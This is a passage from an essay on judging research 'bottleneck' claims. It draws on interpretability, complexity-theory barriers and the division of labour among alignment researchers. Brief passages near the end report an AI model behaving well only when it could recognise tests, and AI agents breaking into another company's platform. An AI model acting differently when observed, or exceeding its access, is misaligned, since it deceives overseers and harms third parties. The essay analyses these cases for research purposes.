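Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares low-effort methods to debugging with print statements, which reveal a little at a time and can mislead, and a full explanation to a debugger, which exposes several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks an explanation of why a safety method works is more likely to stay useful when AI systems change.

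His evidence of progress comes from circuits, the sets of internal parts that together produce one behaviour. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model decides which of two people a sentence refers to. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words, and each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but they do so in models they trained from scratch with very few connections, so the two results are not directly comparable. Training such models is a version of the approach that Bricken and colleagues had given up, except that it limits the connections between neurons rather than only how often neurons are active. Nanda's team see no sign that it will become efficient enough to use on the most capable models.

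Gao also admits that the strictest measures of understanding currently score every method at zero, which is why researchers use weaker ones. A commenter objected that no human mind could hold all the detail in a large model, and that if ambitious researchers settle for good approximations, their goal hardly differs from the pragmatic one. That seems right as a criticism of the word "fully", but a shorter explanation that holds up when researchers try to break it would still offer something probes don't.

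Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on larger models. It replaces part of the network with a more readable substitute built from features, then traces how those features affect one another. In 2025, Anthropic used it to show that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, features for possible rhyming words often become active before the line begins. Few people would have found this with a probe. But Anthropic said the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the substitute matched the original model's output in only about half of cases.

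In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that dictionaries describe what a network represents but not how its weights compute anything, so they break up the weights instead. Each piece responds to one pattern in a layer's input and produces one pattern in the layer's output. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be needed for any given input. The network's output must also stay the same when the unneeded pieces are removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

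The last requirement discourages feature splitting. Suppose the method split the machinery for words beginning with S into one piece for nouns and one for verbs, each with its own copy of the shared part. On a noun, the verb piece should be unnecessary, so including it should not change the output. But it would, because the shared part would be counted twice.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and found less splitting than in dictionaries of features. They then used what they learned to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the computation needed by recovering only the pieces that handle chosen inputs. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that processes CSS, the code that styles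 web pages, with about 7 percent of the computation used for the full decomposition. In a twelve-layer model, they removed or altered memorised passages with almost no effect on anything else.

These edits are better evidence of understanding than a feature with a plausible label, since edits based on a wrong account of the weights would probably have damaged other behaviour. But GPT-3, from 2020, was already about 2,600 times as large as the model Bushnaq and colleagues took apart. Targeting also gives up the complete list that made superposition seem important, because researchers again have to choose what to look for. The question of completeness is still open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, treats the pragmatic and ambitious programs as two of six current approaches, and still lists as an open problem the question of when safety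 requires mechanistic understanding at all.

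## Tests for a bottleneck claim

People have to judge a bottleneck claim before anyone knows how the research will turn out. The cases from genetics, AI and neuroscience suggest six questions, though each would have misled somebody at least once. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, offers stronger evidence, because its researchers have proved that whole classes of method must fail.

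### Six questions

One test is whether the problem recurs in research plans that share few assumptions. Muller came to the problem of gene copying by studying mutation, and Delbrück came to it from physics. They expected very different solutions, so their agreement was evidence that the problem was real, and it was. Common sense in machines is a harder case. McCarthy, Bar-Hillel and Lenat met the same lack of everyday knowledge in planning, translation and expert systems, but none of them foresaw how machines would get it. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a problem exists than of what will solve it.

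One test is to ask what researchers could do tomorrow if they had the answer today. Once Watson and Crick had the pairing rule, biologists could test how cells copy DNA, and they did so within five years. McCarthy predicted that solving the frame problem would make the rest of the research program easy, but Reiter's solution did not. This test leads us to undervalue answers that arrive early, such as backpropagation, which came long before anyone had the computers or data to train a large network with it.

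Another test is whether anyone has looked hard for a way around the problem. Layer-by-layer pretraining seemed essential to deep networks until several groups trained them without it. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it covers only the tools available at the time. Something like Weaver's idea for machine translation eventually worked, but only decades later, when computers and collections of text were large enough.

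A bottleneck claim is easier to trust if outsiders could recognise a solution. Muller's description of gene copying passes this test. The Winograd Schema Challenge was more exact, yet when programs passed it, several of its creators concluded that it had not measured common sense. It is worth asking a claim's proponents in advance whether they would accept a solution that meets their description.

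One test is whether the obstacle is a concept or a lack of methods or data. Bacteriologists had adequate methods for detecting genetic recombination, but a mistaken belief kept them from looking. Most cases are less clear. For example, explaining how genes are copied took both an idea and data on the structure of DNA.

The final test is what the field has achieved without solving the problem. Achievements count against a bottleneck claim only if they bring the field closer to the goal that the problem supposedly blocks. Vision researchers learned to predict the responses of neurons while the binding problem stayed open, which suggests that the problem did not block that work. But geneticists mapped chromosomes for forty years without knowing how genes copy themselves, and the answer still transformed their field.

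### Proofs that a method must fail

Answering these questions takes judgement, though complexity theorists have sometimes been able to replace it with proof. Their central problem is whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check that quickly. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying them all. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

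By the 1970s, nearly all the known proof techniques worked just as well if every program could consult the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step. Theorists say that such proofs relativize. In *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them differ.

Equality holds with an oracle so powerful that guessing a solution no longer saves any work. The other result uses an oracle with a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s, with at most one string of each length. The oracle reveals only whether a given string is on the list. Suppose the task is to find out whether the list contains a string of length 100. Anyone who has the right string can confirm it with one question, but a program without it faces 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and a million questions cover less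 than one part in 10²⁴ of them.

The list has to defeat every fast program, so its designer deals with them one at a time:

1. Choose a length not used before, long enough that the program can't ask about every string.
2. Run the program, and answer "no" whenever it asks about a string of that length.
3. If the program concludes that there is no such string, add one that it never asked about. If it concludes that there is one, add nothing.

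Each program then gives at least one wrong answer. This technique is called diagonalization.

A relativizing proof that P and NP differ would also work with the oracle that makes them equal, where its conclusion is false. A relativizing proof that they are equal would fail in the same way with the oracle that makes them differ. So no relativizing proof can settle the question. This rules out even the relativizing proofs that nobody has tried yet, which decades of failed attempts could not have done.

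Baker, Gill and Solovay's result doesn't rule out proofs that don't relativize, and around 1990 theorists found such a proof, showing that IP equals PSPACE. IP contains the problems whose answers an untrusted but all-powerful prover can establish by responding to a fast checker's questions, and PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) showed in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that this equality fails for almost every oracle. The proof that IP equals PSPACE converts logical formulas into polynomials, which requires knowing how a computation works, and an oracle's workings are hidden. Baker, Gill and Solovay's result was therefore useful to researchers because it showed that a proof settling whether P equals NP needs a step that fails when someone adds an oracle.

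In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier to proving that a problem needs large circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Researchers usually attempt such a proof by looking for a property that no function computed by a small circuit has, then showing that the hard problem has it. Razborov and Rudich called the proof natural if the property meets two further conditions, largeness and constructivity. Aaronson's *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought* explains both. Largeness means that a substantial share of all functions have the property. Constructivity means that a computer can test for the property reasonably quickly, given a complete table of the function's outputs.

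The difficulty comes from cryptography, which relies on pseudorandom functions. Small circuits can compute these functions, but nobody should be able to tell them from truly random functions.

| | Random function | Pseudorandom function |
|---|---|---|
| Can a small circuit compute it? | Almost never | Yes |
| Does it have the property? | Fairly often | Never |

A quick test for the property that a natural proof relies on would distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which would break the cryptography that uses them. So if that cryptography is secure, as it very probably is, no natural proof can show that problems in NP need large circuits.

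This barrier has more gaps than the relativization barrier. It usually depends on the unproved assumption that the cryptography is secure. Viola (2009), in *Natural Proofs*, notes that for one problem, the discrete logarithm, the conclusion needs no assumption. *Almost-natural proofs* (2008) shows that the argument fails if largeness is weakened slightly, and that useful properties of this weaker kind exist. Lipton (2009), in *Who's Afraid of Natural Proofs?*, did not know whether the barrier was a real obstacle. Ryan Williams soon evaded both barriers in a proof about a weak kind of circuit.

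On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a more important proof, about the permanent of a grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. The determinant of a large grid is easy to compute, but the permanent seemed much harder. Both proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks both proofs should avoid the natural proofs barrier because they end with diagonalization.

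The two proofs also don't use Geometric Complexity Theory, a research program that had applied advanced algebraic geometry to the same problem. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) says that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, and that P versus NP is still far out of reach. Barrier theorems had correctly shown that some methods would fail, but not which of the remaining methods would be needed. In the route diagram for a bottleneck claim, a barrier theorem removes some routes but doesn't show that all the others pass through the same point.

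### A barrier that people had only assumed

The problem called 3-SAT is to decide whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy every condition on a long list. Each condition gives three switch settings and is satisfied if at least one of them holds, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. A stronger version, SETH, is that the number of steps the best possible method needs gets ever closer to 2ⁿ as each condition is allowed to involve more switches.

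In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the theorist Bill Gasarch published notes he had written about two years before ETH fell. He wrote that people widely believed ETH, mainly because many had tried and failed to find a faster method, which he said was not mathematical evidence. He wished for a theorem to support the belief but doubted that anyone would find one. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* describes a more direct step from failure to impossibility. All the known approaches to such problems (backtracking, local search and the polynomial method) ran into the same limit, and "for this reason" people hypothesized that no method could beat it. In 2016, Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* said that assumptions like SETH might be false but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove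 them soon.

OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent is at most a constant times n × log log n ÷ √(log n). Leaving out the constant and using logarithms to base 2, it compares with n as follows:

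| Number of switches (n) | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1.00 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.50 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31 |

The share eventually falls below any fixed c, which is enough to refute ETH. But the improvement is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

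The damage was to theory, because many hardness proofs for other problems had assumed ETH or SETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists the first three results below. Anthropic's paper cites the fourth, a well-known theorem about edit distance.

| Result that lost its support | What it assumed |
|---|---|
| Finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes time exponential in n | ETH |
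| Finding k mutual friends takes roughly as long as trying every group of k | ETH |
| Finding two sets with no member in common, among n sets, takes roughly n² steps | SETH |
| Counting the edits that turn one text of length n into another takes roughly n² steps | SETH |

The refutation removes the reason researchers had given for believing these statements, but it doesn't make them false. It also doesn't give a faster method for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

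Two other widely held assumptions, about triples of numbers that add up to zero and shortest paths in networks, were disproved in the same month. Other supposed limits turned out to be real. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts that in October OpenAI's models found a way to multiply n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, and in November they proved that methods built from ordinary arithmetic can do no better. Gasarch had expected either an improvement or a long silence, and had never considered that someone might prove a limit. He compares this with trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, which people were sure was impossible for centuries before they had any idea how to prove it.

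Long failure is therefore some evidence for a barrier, but it can't distinguish a real limit from a shortage of ideas. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, doubts that even ten years of failure by AI would show that known techniques are insufficient, because AI might still not have tried every connection between the parts of mathematics.

The practical side of P versus NP is closer to a bottleneck that has been bypassed. Other methods now handle much of what people had hoped to gain from P equaling NP, except for breaking codes. According to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), "we are running out of examples" of real-world problems that still need P to equal NP.

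### What a handful of cases can show

The philosopher Joseph Pitt questioned arguments from historical cases in *The Dilemma of Case Studies* (2001). If someone chooses a case because it illustrates a thesis, readers can't tell whether the history supports the thesis or only seems to because of how the case was chosen. If someone starts from the case instead, even three cases are too few to generalize from. Someone who believes in conceptual barriers could easily choose the history of DNA, while a skeptic could choose the history of Cyc.

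Hindsight makes the problem worse. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had been told how it ended rated that outcome as more likely than those who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Similarly, Muller's aside about phages looks like a prediction only to readers who know what phages later revealed. Documents written beforehand, such as Lenat's 1985 plan or Gasarch's notes on ETH, are much better evidence.

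Famous examples are also unrepresentative. Textbooks describe barriers that somebody broke, and few people remember a "key problem" that the field stopped mentioning. Records of failure are rare, but one exists for OpenAI's release of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. According to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), the company's AI solved 372 major open problems, under 10 percent of those it was given, so it must have failed on more than 3,000. Nobody has a comparable figure for bottleneck claims.

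A calculation shows how much this matters. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that bottleneck claims are either reliable, in which case half of them are right, or unreliable, in which case a tenth are. Someone who thinks these two possibilities equally likely should give a new claim a 30 percent chance. This person then reads about six past claims, two of which were right:

```
If claims are reliable:      0.5² x 0.5⁴ = 0.0156
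If claims are unreliable:    0.1² x 0.9⁴ = 0.0066
```

A record of two right claims out of six is 2.4 times as probable if such claims are reliable than if they are not, so the estimate for a new claim should rise to 38 percent. But this assumes that people remember right and wrong claims equally well. If they are four times as likely to remember a right one, 80 percent of remembered claims should be right if claims are reliable, and 31 percent if they are unreliable. Two out of six would then suggest that claims are unreliable.

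| How people remember past claims | Odds that claims are reliable | Chance that a new claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong ones equally often | 2.4 to 1 in favour | 38% |
| Right ones four times as often | 21 to 1 against | 12% |
| One or the other, with equal probability | 1.7 to 1 against | 25% |

The same six cases can raise or lower the estimate, depending on an assumption about memory that nobody can check. Someone unsure about that assumption would change their estimate by only five percentage points. Real cases are also less independent than this calculation assumes, since several involve the same people and decades.

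Experts often make only small updates, even on evidence from their own subject. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation of ETH, and raised it to 96 percent after the proofs about the permanent. The first change implies that he considered the refutation about 1.7 times as likely if P equals NP as if it doesn't. The history of genetics is much less closely related to AI alignment than ETH is to P versus NP, so it should usually change people's confidence less.

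Cases are still useful in ways that don't depend on frequencies. A single counterexample can refute a general statement, such as "nobody can improve engines without a theory of heat". Cases can also help people decide what to ask about a new claim. The answers should come from the details of that claim, which deserve most of the weight.

### Four claims from alignment

The table applies the six questions to the claims about the sharp left turn, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), natural abstraction and superposition.

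| | Sharp left turn | ELK | Natural abstraction | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it recur in plans that share few assumptions? | Disputed. Soares finds it in other people's plans, but some of them disagree. | Partly. It resembles MIRI's diamond problem, which ARC knew about. | Partly. Three researchers converged on it, after years of discussion with one another. | Only within reverse-engineering. Probes don't need a solution. |
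| What could people do with the answer? | Keep an AI's goal stable as its abilities grow, though it might still resist correction. | Ask an AI whether someone has tampered with the cameras. | Test whether human concepts exist in an AI. How networks represent them would remain open. | List a network's features and begin tracing its computations. |
| Has anyone looked for a way around? | Yes, but no AI has yet put those plans to a decisive test. | Partly. ARC's 197 prize entries were attempts to solve it, not to avoid it. | Yes. Wentworth accepts that several approaches avoid it, but expects them to fail anyway. | Yes. Simple methods work for chosen behaviours but give no complete list. |
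| Could outsiders recognise a solution? | Hardly. Soares could not specify his thresholds in advance. | Partly. One counterexample defeats a proposal, but finding none doesn't prove success. | Partly. The theory should be able to find gliders in the Game of Life. | Partly. A complete list would do, but "feature" has no settled definition. |
| Is the obstacle a concept? | Probably, if it is real. Nobody can describe even an impractically slow solution. | Probably in the worst case. Existing tools work fairly well in easier ones. | Yes. The main thing missing is a definition. | Partly. Better tools help, but features may be the wrong unit. |
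| What has the field done without solving it? | Spread AI's abilities to many fields without a clear sharp left turn. | Recovered facts that models misreport, when researchers knew the answers. | Built models that use human concepts in ordinary situations. | Detected harmful requests and explained some small circuits. |
| Likely reply from its holders | The turn is still ahead, so good behaviour now proves little. | Success on known facts says little about facts that people can't check. | A concept that works in conversation may fail when a powerful system optimizes for it. | Probes find only the dangers that people look for. |

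Nearly all the replies in the last row make the same point, that success on today's tasks does not show success on the harder task that matters. The point is sound, because weaker systems alone can't refute a claim about very capable AI. By the same reasoning, good results so far can't confirm the claims, so their support has to come from argument or from experiments that reproduce the feared difficulty in a smaller system. Soares offers mostly argument. His claim has the weakest entry on recognition. It could still be true, but other people could work on the problem for years without agreeing whether they had made progress.

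Only ELK has anything like a barrier theorem, Friedl and colleagues' proof about training based only on behaviour. Like the relativization result, it applies even to methods that nobody has tried. But it doesn't rule out ARC's approach, which works through a network's internals, so it supports that approach more than it supports the claim that nobody can build safe AI without solving ELK.

For superposition, the most informative missing result is a comparison between a method that recovers features and simpler methods, tested on dangers that researchers have hidden from the people searching for them. If only the method that recovers features found the dangers, that would be evidence for the reply in the last row. Wentworth's claim is easier to test, by seeing whether a calculation can pick out gliders in the Game of Life without being told what to look for.

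## Attacking the barrier or building up to it

A problem can block a whole research program and still be a poor one to attack directly. Muller was right in 1922 that copying was the deepest question about the gene, but most of the experiments he suggested revealed nothing about how genes copy themselves. Whether to attack a problem directly also depends on whether anyone has a promising way to start, how much each extra researcher would add, how much time is left, and whether incremental science would bring the answer closer anyway.

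### Problems without an attack

In *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) described asking the chemists he ate lunch with at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, then which of these they were working on, and finally why they were at Bell Labs if their work was unimportant. Hamming counted a problem as important only if researchers had a way to attack it, so his questions were not advice to go straight for the biggest problem. He said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. These were not important problems "because we do not have an attack".

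In this sense, a problem's importance changes with the available tools. Gene copying became more important between 1922 and 1952 because chemists learned to separate the bases of DNA and physicists learned to make radioactive isotopes.

Hamming wanted researchers to remember the problems they couldn't yet attack. He thought great scientists keep 10 to 20 of them in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one. For years he reserved Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his time, for large questions. He also warned against working only on large questions. He said famous scientists often stop planting "the little acorns" that grow into large results, and he thought this had happened to Claude Shannon after information theory.

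The weakness of Hamming's criterion is that people often find an attack only by working on a problem that doesn't seem to have one. Spending a tenth of the week on such problems is a reasonable compromise for one person, but a field also has to decide how many people should work on the barrier full time.

### How many people on each approach

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so the community never finds the structure, even though each chemist made a sensible choice.

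The community could have done better by dividing the work. Each extra researcher usually adds less than the one before, so at some point the next person is more useful in the less promising group. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, of which at most one can work. If n people make a direct attack and m do incremental science, let the chances of success be:

```
Direct attack:         0.3 x (1 - e^(-n/10))
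Incremental science:   0.6 x (1 - e^(-m/40))
```

The 0.3 is the chance that a direct attack can work, and the bracketed term is the chance that n people finish in time if it can. That second chance is 63 percent for ten people and 95 percent for thirty. Incremental science is twice as likely to be the right approach, but it needs four times as many people to make the same progress. These numbers are only illustrative. Because at most one approach can work, the total chance of success is the sum of the chances for the two approaches.

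| Direct attack | Incremental science | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55% |
| 10 | 90 | 73% |
| 26 | 74 | 78% |
| 50 | 50 | 73% |
| 100 | 0 | 30% |

At the best split, moving one more person either way gains nothing. That happens when 0.03e^(−n/10) equals 0.015e^(−m/40), which gives n ≈ 25.5.

The first ten people to move from incremental science to the direct attack lower the incremental approach's chance of success by little more than one percentage point and give the direct attack a 19 percent chance of success. After that, the exact split matters much less, since any split with 17 to 37 people on the direct attack comes within two percentage points of the best result. The big loss comes from having nobody work on one of the approaches. Even if the direct attack had only a 2 percent chance of being the right approach, about four people should still try it.

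Kitcher derived a general rule for approaches that respond equally fast to extra researchers. By this rule, with 100 researchers and the slower of the two rates above, everyone should choose the better approach only if it is at least about twelve times as promising as the other.

He also asked how a field could reach a good split with nobody in charge. Suppose researchers want a prize, and everyone who uses the successful approach is equally likely to win it. They will leave a crowded approach for a less crowded one. With the numbers above, they stop moving when 38 people are on the direct attack and 62 on incremental science. That split gives a 77 percent chance of success, almost as good as the best plan, so personal ambition can help a field divide its effort.

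This doesn't always work. Some approaches achieve little until enough people join. One person who switches gains nothing, so everyone may stay where they are unless a whole laboratory moves together. The model also assumes that researchers know each approach's prospects and what everyone else is doing. Michael Weisberg reports in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of such models and got qualitatively different behaviour.

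### What changes the best split

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Direct attack | Incremental science | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 26 | 74 | 78% |
| Half as much time | 31 | 69 | 58% |
| A quarter as much time | 42 | 58 | 38% |
| The direct attack has only a 10 percent chance of working in time, however many people join | 17 | 83 | 61% |
| Four incremental researchers also help the direct attack as much as one person working on it | 4 | 96 | 83% |
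| Two people on the direct attack also help incremental science as much as one person working on it | 35 | 65 | 81% |

In this example, a deadline favours the direct attack over incremental science, because a few people can finish the attack quickly if it works at all. A deadline favours incremental science if the missing idea takes many years to develop regardless of how many people look for it, as in the fourth row. A shortage of time therefore supports neither approach until someone says which would be faster.

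The best division of researchers changes most when incremental results also help the direct attack, because then almost nobody has to work on the barrier full time. DNA was partly such a case. Chargaff's measurements and the X-ray photographs would have been useful whatever the mechanism of copying turned out to be, and Watson and Crick needed both. Kitcher's imaginary molecule looks like DNA, but the two methods of finding its structure are alternatives, whereas the real model-builders failed until they had good measurements. Before dividing people between two approaches, a field should check whether the approaches compete.

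### Keeping a minority approach alive

Fields can also abandon a good approach too early. By the early 1950s some doctors had observed bacteria in the stomach and reported treating ulcers successfully with antibiotics, while others blamed excess acid. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory for over twenty years. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, kept treating patients with antibiotics, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that a bacterium causes most ulcers.

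Researchers can settle on the worse of two options without being careless. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this with simulated researchers who choose between two treatments, observe their own results and those of their contacts, and use whichever treatment currently looks better. A run of bad luck can turn everyone against the better treatment, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. In his simulations, groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner than groups in which each person had only two contacts, but they were more likely to agree on the worse treatment.

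Some philosophers took this as a reason for scientists to share less. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner reran the model with a wider range of values for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2016) and found that the benefit appears only when learning is very hard. Zollman's treatments worked 50 and 50.1 percent of the time. With six researchers, the benefit of fewer contacts shrank to about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and effectively disappeared at 53 percent. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore call reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

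They do accept Zollman's broader finding that a field benefits from temporary disagreement. In his model, stubborn researchers can keep a minority approach alive even when everyone shares results, but researchers who are both stubborn and isolated may never agree. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2022) examines practical ways to maintain variety, such as having funders coordinate which topics people study. Such measures seem better than withholding evidence, and they don't require anyone to be unreasonable.

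### The streetlight dispute

John Wentworth thinks alignment researchers have made roughly the same mistake as Kitcher's chemists. In December 2024 he published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which argues that most researchers choose easy problems over plausible bottlenecks. It compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

One of his two explanations is selection. Alice spends a few months on ELK, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for other work. Bob studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Over time, the field fills up with people like Bob.

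Wentworth calls his other explanation "flinching away". In his example, Carol realises that tampering with sensors can make a problem undetectable, and wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without relying on sensors. She sees no way to begin and within seconds returns to an easier problem. She finds a reason for the switch only afterwards, for example that the easier problem will help with near-term AI. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he says often see a way to start, and letting them form a mostly separate community.

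Selection of this kind probably happens, but as Wentworth acknowledges, it would fill a field with tractable work whether or not that work was useful. It can explain why effort is misallocated, but to show that it is misallocated, Wentworth relies on earlier arguments, including Soares's review of other people's plans. By Hamming's criterion, Alice was right to leave because she had no way to attack the problem.

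Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, replied that Wentworth was far too confident about Alice and Bob. The best-known objections to ELK and debate concern worst cases, and nobody has proved that both must fail on the AI systems people actually build. He cited published experiments that nobody would have run if they had thought these problems were hopeless. He also argued that new research directions often emerge while people iterate on old ones, so a field can't identify all its useful problems in advance. He hopes a patchwork of methods will make AI safe enough to help with further alignment research, though he also supports work on entirely new approaches.

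Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who defends ambitious interpretability, compared alignment with the rest of AI. He estimated that at least 90 percent of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference contribute nothing towards general AI, yet AI has advanced very quickly. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper that showed how predictably language models improve with size. Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work also gets the most attention. Gao answered that this was true of AI too for a long time.

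Their exchange did narrow the disagreement. Wentworth proposed asking whether a piece of work will still matter once people have solved the rest of the problem in ways nobody can predict. By that standard, he thought interpretability could plausibly be on track if it had about ten times as much time. He dismissed several other kinds of work that Gao defended, including attempts to produce small examples of deceptive AI. Another commenter complained that critics like Wentworth repeat their general objection without connecting it to the details of the research. A later review of *The Field of AI Alignment* said that much of the supposed streetlighting was researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems.

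The worked example suggests that the two sides could agree on more than their diagnoses imply. Suppose Wentworth's pessimism is right and incremental science has only a 2 percent chance of being the right approach. With the other numbers unchanged, the best split is 53 people on the direct attack and 47 on incremental science, because 53 people are almost certain to finish the direct attack if it can work. Moving nearly everyone to the barrier makes sense only if nearly all of them can do useful work there, and Wentworth says that few people can make progress on it. Someone as optimistic about incremental science as the original example would still want 26 people on the barrier. If a large majority of the field avoids the hard problems, as Wentworth says, both sides have a reason to move some people to the barrier.

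### When testing needs a theory

Wentworth's case is strongest where people can't see their failures. Engineers usually improve a design by building it, testing it and fixing whatever breaks. This works only if the test reveals the problem that matters, and engineers may need a theory to know whether it will.

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, is an example. In 1953 engineers repeatedly pressurised a section of its cabin, which survived about 16,000 cycles. The next year two Comets broke up in the air after 1,290 and 900 flights. Before that test, the engineers had loaded the same section to twice its normal pressure to check its strength. This slightly stretched the metal at its weakest points, which made it much more resistant to fatigue. With a better theory of fatigue, they would have known that the cabin they tested no longer resembled the cabins in service.

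Investigators later put a whole aircraft in a water tank, pressurised it repeatedly, and reproduced the failure. Iteration eventually worked, but only because the crashes were impossible to miss and the industry could recover from them. Steam engines improved without thermodynamics for similar reasons. The argument for theory therefore applies mainly to failures that stay hidden or nobody can undo.

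Some AI failures are visible and others are hidden. Investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests until researchers suppressed its ability to recognise tests. The researchers found this by experiment, without a general theory, which supports Kidd, but they had to suspect the problem before they could test for it.

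### Researchers whose work does not add up

The example with 100 researchers assumes that adding people makes success before the deadline more likely. In 2022 Soares doubted this for the most original alignment research. He said the people who do it don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would not finish in a quarter of the time. Each follows a different intuition in a new direction. He thought Christiano's work did not speed up Yudkowsky's, and that Wentworth's did not speed up either of theirs. Assistants and collaborators might double one leader's pace, but he had tried and failed to get several leaders to pursue the same direction.

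Suppose each leader's idea has an independent 5 percent chance of being right, and a right idea takes 30 years to work out. With ten leaders, the chance that at least one is right is about 40 percent. But the answer still takes 30 years to arrive, so hiring ten more leaders will not help if the deadline is 15 years away.

Soares considered this a healthy way for a young field to explore, but also a reason to worry about time. It is a reason to reconsider incremental science, too. Measurements and tools accumulate fairly well because people with different ideas can use the same ones. Nirenberg and Matthaei borrowed one of their procedures from cancer research. If alignment researchers can't combine their theories, sharing tools may be the best way to speed up each other's work.

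### Ngo's retrospectives

Richard Ngo, who worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks incremental science also did hidden harm. In two retrospectives published in 2026, he argued that the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities but largely did the opposite. The second, *What just happened?*, traces this history at the leading AI companies.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers interested in alignment helped develop it, partly as a step towards supervising AI systems that people can't easily check. It also made language models much more useful. People preferred the answers of one model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times as large. According to Ngo, ChatGPT used methods from the project that produced the smaller model,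 and much of its code came from another project that some researchers had justified as alignment work. ChatGPT brought billions of dollars into AI.

Ngo also criticises the argument that advancing AI now is safe, or even helpful, because some other shortage will limit progress later. For example, people defended faster work on algorithms by saying that hardware was the real constraint, and then others found reasons to invest in hardware. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always something that nobody in AI safety has yet decided to work on. This is a good reason to ask anyone who relies on such a bottleneck what would happen if somebody removed it.

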